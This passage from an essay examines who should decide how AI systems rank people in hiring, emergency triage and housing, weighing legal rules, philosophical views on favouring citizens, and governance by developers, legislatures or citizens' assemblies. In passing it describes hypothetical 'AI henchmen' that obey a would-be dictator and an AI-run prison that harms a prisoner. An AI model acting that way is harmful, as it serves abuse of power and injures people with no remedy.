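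People can also retrain the model, as Perplexity did with a DeepSeek model and Mazeika and colleagues did with a Meta model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model usually takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original, which is far more than it takes to change how a model ranks people.

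Open models make it harder for governments to impose any rule, good or bad. Albergotti expects states to have more trouble controlling AI than they had with social media, partly because open models are becoming small enough to run on a phone. Dissidents could spread a version that criticises an authoritarian ruler, and an employer could remove a correction that had stopped a model from marking down women.

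Governments can still regulate the organizations that use a model after its weights are released. A hospital in Berlin that downloads a model and changes it to count non-citizens' interests half as much has to obey the same laws as one that buys the service from OpenAI. Open weights therefore undermine rules that depend on the developer's cooperation much more than rules for hospitals, employers and public offices. This gives governments that want equal treatment a strong reason to regulate the decisions these organizations make as well as the models they use.

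### One hiring tool in four markets

Suppose a company builds a tool that reads résumés and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. It wants to sell the tool to a private employer in Denver, an employer in Dublin, a recruiter in Shanghai and a US federal agency, using the same language model for all four.

The company's first obstacle is access to models, which has nothing to do with discrimination. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, and several US agencies have banned DeepSeek from their devices. The company could get around this by running an American open-weight model itself.

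| Customer | What the law requires | Real conflict | What the company can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver employer | No illegal discrimination. From January 2027, an explanation after a rejection and, if commercially reasonable, human review | With the federal agency, over citizenship | Notices and review procedure |
| Dublin employer | No illegal discrimination or social scoring. From December 2027, checks for bias and human oversight | With the federal agency, over citizens-only hiring | Tests and records, and the model itself if the tests find bias |
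| Shanghai recruiter | Fair automated decisions. Also limits on political content if the public can chat with the tool | With the federal agency, over political answers | Filters or a separate chatbot |
| US federal agency | Mostly citizens only, with a preference for veterans. The language model must also be ideologically neutral | With the other three, as described above | Eligibility rules applied after scoring, and contract documents |

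Most of the requirements differ only in strictness, so in every market the company could test the tool for bias to the European standard and have a trained person review rejections. Colorado doesn't require the bias tests but allows them. Google's use policy for its AI models bars customers from automating high-stakes hiring decisions without human supervision, so a company that built on Gemini would need such a reviewer anyway.

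US hiring rules on citizenship do conflict. Most permanent federal civil service jobs are open only to US citizens and nationals, while a private employer in Denver generally may not reject a permanent resident for not being a citizen. If a federal agency and the Denver employer used the same model, always considering citizenship would break the law in Denver, and never considering it would let the agency hire people it isn't allowed to hire.

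The company can solve this by leaving citizenship out of the model and letting the agency apply its rules afterwards. Suppose Ana is a permanent resident, Ben is a citizen, and Carla is a citizen and a veteran who gets 5 extra points under the traditional federal system.

| Applicant | Model's score | Place in Denver | Federal score | Place at the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 91 | 1 | Not eligible | None |
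| Ben | 89 | 2 | 89 | 2 |
| Carla | 86 | 3 | 91 | 1 |

The model scores everyone the same way. The priority rules are in a separate step, where a lawyer can read them and Ana can see why the agency turned her down. If the law changes, developers can update the rules without retraining the model.

The conflict over politics matters less for a tool that only scores résumés. An answer about Xinjiang that satisfied a federal contract might break China's rules, and a model trained to uphold socialist values would be hard to sell as neutral, but a résumé scorer has no reason to discuss Xinjiang. If only the recruiter's staff use it, China's rules on public chatbots probably don't apply. If the recruiter adds a chatbot for job seekers, the company can limit the chatbot's topics or use a different model for the conversation, and still use the shared model to score résumés.

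Bias correction is the hardest part to limit to one market, because it may require changing the shared model. Suppose the European tests show that the model deducts points for career breaks, which women take more often, and that the breaks don't predict worse work in these jobs. Removing the deduction would make the scores more accurate in every market, and the federal neutrality rule shouldn't prevent that. The company should still keep the test results, in case an official mistakes the correction for ideology. The company can't add points for every woman instead, because Title VII forbids that both in Denver and at the agency.

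The company also has to be careful about what the model learns from customers' data. Suppose it retrains the model a year later on hiring records from all four customers. The agency's records show that it never hired anyone like Ana, but not that the reason was citizenship. The model could learn to treat foreign degrees as a sign of a weak applicant and lower Ana's score from 91 to 88, which would put her behind Ben in Denver. To prevent this, the company has to leave the agency's records out of the training data, or at least remove every applicant the agency rejected for a reason that applies only there.

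## Who should decide, and within what limits?

A company can keep a priority rule separate from its model, as in the hiring example, but somebody still has to decide whether the rule should exist. In a democracy, the elected legislature is the obvious choice, but it also has the most power to abuse the decision.

### The case for governments

If a government sets no priorities, the developer usually sets them instead, or training produces a ranking that nobody noticed, as in the two-patient example. Voters can remove a government whose rules they dislike, but they can't remove the management of OpenAI or DeepSeek. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that a system can work well and still lack legitimacy, which requires a widespread belief among the people subject to a power that its holders use it rightfully. The main example is social media, where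 platforms gave people new ways to speak, but users still asked why a few firms should set the rules. Meta created an Oversight Board that publishes reasoned opinions like a court. In Abiri's view, such a board can justify how a company moderates posts but not why the company should have that power. By the same reasoning, a developer could publish every weight in its hospital model and hear every appeal without showing patient A that it had the right to choose.

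This argument is about what people accept, and people sometimes accept unjust governments. It shows that elected bodies have a public acceptance that companies lack, but it doesn't show that elected bodies will choose well.

Some lawyers make a stronger claim about life-and-death programming, based on the state's duty to protect life on the roads. They argue that private people may not decide who dies, except in emergencies such as defending their own lives. A manufacturer that programs a car in advance faces no emergency, so neither it nor the car's owner should choose whom the car sacrifices. A state that stays out of the matter is still making a choice, because people will die whom a different rule would have saved.

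That argument supports legal limits better than it supports a complete legal ranking. Carmakers already make decisions that affect who dies, such as how high to build a bonnet, and legislators mostly restrict those decisions instead of making them. Legislators could treat crash software the same way, as Germany roughly did, by forbidding the worst rankings and leaving the rest to engineers.

### The case against

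In the 1930s, Belgian colonial officials in Rwanda began to record each person's ethnic group on an identity card. In 1994, killers at roadblocks used the cards to pick out Tutsi. A government that makes hospitals and landlords connect their AI systems to a register of citizenship or caste may only want to add a few points to some housing applications. But the next government inherits the connection and can quickly change how much citizenship or caste counts.

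Elections protect some people much better than others. In most countries non-citizens can't vote in national elections, and in many countries prisoners can't either. Patient A can't vote for the legislature that might set the weight at 0.5. So the claim that elected bodies answer to the people affected is weakest for rules based on legal status.

Governments could also use AI to stay in power. *Law-Following AI*, a law review article about AI agents (systems that carry out whole tasks on a computer), points out that an elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse. Agents loyal only to their boss, which the article calls "AI henchmen", would remove that obstacle.

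The article also describes a warden who punishes a prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop a daily medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. Under American law, the prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the system isn't a legal person and the state may be immune.

Scale also matters. Suppose 1,000 officials each handle 1,000 benefit claims a year, and a minister secretly orders them to delay claims from one minority. If a tenth of them refuse, the order isn't applied to their 100,000 claims, and 100 disgruntled people know about it. If one model handles all one million claims, the minister needs the help of only a few engineers.

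Defenders of government can reasonably reply that the danger comes from relying on one model, whoever controls it. A company could change the same setting just as quickly, with no opposition party to question it. One model is also easier to correct than 1,000 officials, since a single audit can find the problem and a single update can fix it. Where states have stopped persecuting minorities, they have usually done so through constitutions, courts and elections, not by handing the decision to businesses.

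Critics can answer that people can leave a company more easily than a country, and that companies can't imprison anyone. An applicant rejected by one developer's tool may also do better with another's, while a government's ranking applies throughout the country. But having several developers helps less if their models' rankings converge, as the evidence on exchange rates suggests. Patients and job applicants also rarely choose the model that ranks them.

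A government's claim to set these priorities depends largely on whether the person who loses can get the decision overturned. Abiri asks for reasons that ordinary people can follow, an impartial review, and remedies that fix the rule as well as the individual result. Independent courts and a free press allow a government to offer these things, and a government without such institutions has little claim to set anybody's priorities, however efficiently it would do so.

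### May a state favour its own citizens?

Governments spend far more on their own citizens than on foreigners, and few people object. It doesn't follow that a government may order an AI system to prefer citizens whenever they compete with foreigners.

*What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (Goodin, 1988) begins with cases where states must treat foreigners better than their own citizens. International law has traditionally let a state conscript its citizens but not foreigners. A state may let a factory's fumes harm its own people, but not people across the border. American law capped damages for a nuclear accident at $560 million, but international law would not have recognised the cap if a reactor in Detroit had polluted Canada. These rules would be strange if shared nationality were simply a reason to treat someone better.

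Goodin argues that everybody has the same general duties to everybody else, and that borders divide up the work. If hundreds of people on a beach all tried to save one drowning swimmer, they would get in each other's way, so a lifeguard is given the job. Hospitals assign each patient to a particular doctor for similar reasons. On this view, a state looks after its citizens because they have been assigned to it, not because they are worth more than other people.

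If Goodin is right, a state may put its citizens first only because everyone else supposedly has a state too. Refugees and stateless people have no state, or have one that has failed them. Goodin compares them to a patient whom a hospital forgot to assign to a doctor, and who is therefore every doctor's responsibility. No particular state has to take in a particular refugee, but it is wrong for a state to press its citizens' claims strongly at refugees' expense. An AI system that always put asylum seekers last would contradict Goodin's theory.

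The political philosopher David Miller gives nationality more importance. He sees nations as communities that people have reason to value for their own sake, and thinks special duties are part of belonging to one, as they are part of friendship. But Miller sets limits too. According to *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, a person who can save a stranger from death without much sacrifice must do so at home or abroad, and must accept as much risk for a foreigner as for a compatriot. When two people are in equal danger and the rescuer can save only one, Miller would usually choose the compatriot. He thinks the foreigner has no right to complain, because saving either person fulfills the duty.

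A rescuer on a beach applies this tie-breaker once, but software would apply it to every tie. Suppose a hospital's system faces 1,000 exact ties between a citizen and a foreigner, and whoever misses treatment dies. If the hospital drew lots, about 500 foreigners would get treatment, but with Miller's tie-breaker none would. All the foreigners could complain about that rule, even if none could complain about a single rescuer's choice. Miller concedes something similar about race. A rescuer who saves the white victim because of race doesn't violate the Black victim's right to rescue, but does show disrespect, and violates any right against discrimination. So Miller's tie-breaker depends on nationality being more like friendship than like race.

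Singer (2004), in *Outsiders*, doubts that our intuitions can settle this. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick listed the people his contemporaries thought they owed special kindness, including family, friends, fellow countrymen and perhaps members of their own race. Favoring one's own race once seemed natural to many people, but hardly any philosopher would defend it now. Singer therefore asks whether each kind of partiality has an impartial justification.

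Favouring one's own children passes this test. Children generally do better with loving parents, and suppressing parents' feelings would place a heavy burden on them and achieve little. Some early Israeli kibbutzim raised children in communal houses and discouraged special affection, but mothers crept in at night to hold their own. Favouring compatriots mostly fails the test. Singer accepts that dividing responsibility among states can be efficient, but only if each state has the resources to do its share. In some countries $1,000 was three times the average annual income, while in a rich country it would barely support a family for a month. Singer also doubts that, except in wartime, people have much natural desire to help strangers just because they are compatriots.

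Goodin agrees that a bad division of resources calls for a new one, so the disagreement is largely about what a rich state owes in the meantime. In *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?*, Abizadeh and Gilabert (2008) offer a way to combine the two sides. They argue that some relationships are valuable for their own sake and create real duties, but only within limits set by the equal moral worth of all people. A state might then spend more on its own citizens' schools, but it couldn't treat a foreigner's life as worth half a citizen's.

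### Floods, flats and emergency rooms

Suppose a river floods two countries, and one of them uses software to direct its rescue helicopters. If both countries have enough helicopters, it makes sense for each to search its own side, and Goodin, Miller and Singer could all accept that. But suppose the neighbour has none, and the next flight could save either five citizens or twenty foreigners. Singer would send it across the river. Goodin's theory supports the same choice, since people whose own state can't protect them become everyone's responsibility.

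Miller's answer is harder to predict. The duty of rescue covers people on both banks, but Miller also allows partiality between them, and doesn't say how many more foreigners it would take to outweigh that partiality. *What do we owe others as a matter of global justice* (2008) criticises Miller's wider theory for similarly leaving it unclear how strong duties to foreigners are compared with duties to compatriots. This vagueness is a bigger problem for software than for a person, because someone has to set an exact number in the software.

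Partiality is easier to defend in public housing. Public housing depends on people who pay taxes and obey the same laws, and it seems fair that they should have a special claim to what they jointly provide. But this reasoning favours residents more than citizens. A foreigner who has worked and paid taxes in a city for ten years has contributed more to its housing than a citizen who has just returned from twenty years abroad. Under Goodin's theory, the city also shouldn't shut out refugees, who have nowhere else to claim a home.

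None of the three philosophers gives much support to the 0.5 weight in emergency care. Patient A would gain 60 percentage points from the treatment and patient B 40, so they aren't tied and Miller's tie-breaker doesn't apply. Even if they were tied, the hospital could draw lots instead.

A talk titled *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* goes further and argues for adding randomness to algorithmic decisions, on the grounds that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. A weighted lottery, for example, would give A a 60% chance of treatment and B a 40% chance. Over 1,000 such pairs, the treatment would save about 520 people, compared with 600 if every A got it. About 80 more deaths is a serious loss to accept in order to give every B a chance, but it is smaller than the 200 that would result from giving priority to citizens.

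A state can reasonably tell an AI system to favour residents when the system distributes something residents provide together, but the case for favouring them is much weaker when the system decides who survives.

### Four ways to divide the power

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel argues that the task is to find principles for AI that people with different beliefs could accept as fair. He rejects the alternative of finding the true moral theory and building it into machines, because reasonable people would still reject the theory and would experience it as domination. He considers three methods for finding fair principles: looking for values that people already share, such as human rights; asking what they would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society; and voting. He also denies that governing a territory gives anyone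 the right to determine how people use AI there.

**Developers decide and publish their rules.** Developers know their models best and can correct a bad rule within weeks. Publication also gives critics specific rules to challenge. But published principles often leave the decision to someone else. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites evidence that in a substantial share of the comparisons used to train models, the principles conflict or don't favour either answer. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) studies the annotators who must then choose an answer, and finds that they implicitly rank the principles as they go. It warns of "alignment-washing", in which a list of principles creates a false sense that the model is ethical.

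In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling make the related argument that the popular aim of making AI helpful, honest and harmless gives too little guidance when several parties are involved. When helping B harms A, the hospital's model can't determine whom to help from the instruction to "be helpful".

**Legislatures decide.** To put this into practice, *Law-Following AI* proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, serve their users only within the law and refuse illegal orders. Engineers wouldn't have to translate every statute into code, because current models can read and reason about laws. The article calls this more legitimate than aligning AI with a developer's own values, which many people distrust. In early 2024, for example, Google's image generator refused to draw a white couple but drew couples of other races.

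Such an agent responds to injustice differently depending on its source. The proposal is most useful when an official gives an order that violates the constitution, because the agent refuses. If the law allows an unjust ranking but doesn't require it, the agent may go along with its user unless the developer has added other limits. If a valid statute requires the ranking, the agent must carry it out to obey the law.

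The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 shows how bad the last case can be. It let American officials order bystanders to help capture people who had escaped from slavery. Some Northerners refused or hid the fugitives, and some juries wouldn't convict them. An agent that followed every law would have helped capture the fugitives.

The article leaves open which laws agents should follow, but it treats core parts of constitutional, criminal and tort law as the most important and suggests that agents might be allowed to take some legal risks. A statute that ranks people could fall outside that core, but someone would still have to decide what the core includes. If developers instead let models refuse any law they judge unjust, one company's values again determine the outcome, this time in millions of cases.

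**Citizens' assemblies decide.** *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes that each country write a constitution for AI and require developers to train all advanced models on it. The public would first learn about AI, then contribute proposals through hearings, assemblies and online consultations. A smaller group of experts, policymakers and stakeholders would draft the text in relative privacy, and the public would debate and ratify the result. An "AI Court" would then hear complaints, and developers could train later models on its rulings. For instance, a ruling against a lender that turned down qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods could teach later models to avoid doing the same.

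Ordinary people can help decide questions like these. In 2023 Anthropic trained a model on principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens chosen largely at random recommended ending the constitutional ban on most abortions, and voters agreed in 2018. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) notes that developers can train a model on written principles whether they come from experts or from the affected public. But Abiri admits that developers can't constantly retrain models already in use, so someone who won a case in the AI Court might have to wait for the next model.

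Random selection can also leave out a small group entirely. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random assembly of 100 people has a 13% chance of including none of its members (0.98^100).

Voting may not even produce a consistent ranking when, for example, an assembly has to rank local residence, need and time on the waiting list as grounds for allocating housing.

| Share of the assembly | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
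|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Residence | Need | Waiting time |
| One third | Need | Waiting time | Residence |
| One third | Waiting time | Residence | Need |

Two thirds of voters prefer residence to need, two thirds prefer need to waiting time, and two thirds prefer waiting time to residence. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the winner. Legislatures have the same problem, but they have established procedures for dealing with it.

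**Legislatures decide within limits set by rights.** Under this proposal, elected bodies set priorities but can't remove certain protections, which courts enforce. Gabriel finds human rights a promising source for these protections, because people accept them for different religious and philosophical reasons. But the most widely accepted rights are mainly prohibitions, such as the right not to suffer violence. They rule out some actions but don't determine whom a hospital should treat first. Rights to goods such as healthcare would give more guidance, but they have less support.

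### Three orders

Suppose a government orders AI systems to rank people by caste, to ignore disability in triage, or to favour local residents for scarce housing.

| Who decides | Rank by caste | Ignore disability in triage | Favour residents for housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Depends on each company's limits | Unclear from general fairness rules | Probably follow local law |
| Legislature | Whatever the majority passes | Clear if the law defines "ignore" | Clear |
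| Citizens' assembly | Depends on the other castes' votes | Depends on how members weigh lives saved against equal chances | Likely yes, without hearing from outsiders |
| Legislature above a floor | Forbids ranking a caste as inferior, but quotas need an exception | Forbids valuing disabled lives less, but may not settle the use of survival forecasts | Allowed, with no answer on how much |

The order to rank people by caste is the easiest to condemn and shows most clearly why a legislature needs limits. About one in six Indians belongs to the Scheduled Castes, so a randomly selected assembly of 100 would include about 17 members from those castes, and the others could easily outvote them. A developer might refuse the order, but OpenAI's published rules allow a legal requirement to justify unequal treatment, so the company's only remaining ground for refusal would be its vaguer ban on persecution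 and exclusion.

A set of minimum rights protects these people best, provided it is worded carefully. A ban on any use of caste would also abolish India's job quotas. If the ban covers only rankings that keep a caste disadvantaged, a court has to decide which rankings those are, and a candidate who loses a job to the quota will argue that the quota is one of them.

The order to ignore disability clearly forbids a system from treating a disabled person's life as less valuable. But a lung disease may be both a disability and the reason a patient is less likely to survive, and the order doesn't make clear whether the system may use the survival forecast in that case.

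The veil of ignorance doesn't settle it either, because people choosing impartially can still disagree about how much risk to accept. In the German triage example, patients with survival chances of 90% and 30% compete for one bed. Assuming neither will survive without it, someone who doesn't know which patient they will be has a 45% chance of survival if the bed goes to the patient more likely to survive, and 30% if the hospital draws lots. That favours the first rule. But if the second patient is disabled, the first rule gives the disabled patient no chance, while the lottery gives them 15%, and Gabriel thinks people behind the veil might want to protect the worst-off.

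Legislatures, not AI developers, should decide how a city ranks residents and newcomers for housing. Suppose a city has 100 free homes a year, and 1,000 residents and 100 newcomers on its waiting list. If every resident comes first, the newcomers wait at least ten years, even if no more residents join the list. If the city reserves a fifth of the homes for newcomers, it houses all of them within five years, and the last resident waits up to 12 and a half years instead of ten. A court might strike down the residents-first rule as exclusion, but it couldn't derive the one-fifth share from human rights. People who would like to move to the city have no vote in the council or its citizens' assembly, so they depend on the human rights floor for protection.

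A minimum protection, such as a rule against ranking people, is also only as secure as the institutions that enforce it. After winning a two-thirds majority in 2010, Hungary's governing party enlarged the constitutional court and wrote a new constitution. A government that can do this can also remove such a rule.

Making the floor impossible to change would create a different problem. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to the morality of the present, because people in the past accepted serious injustices they failed to recognise. The 1966 UN Covenant doesn't list disability among the forbidden grounds for discrimination, and Germany added disability to its constitution only in 1994. One solution is to let legislatures add protections but not remove them, though a majority could still add a "right" of citizens to come first and present it as one more protection.
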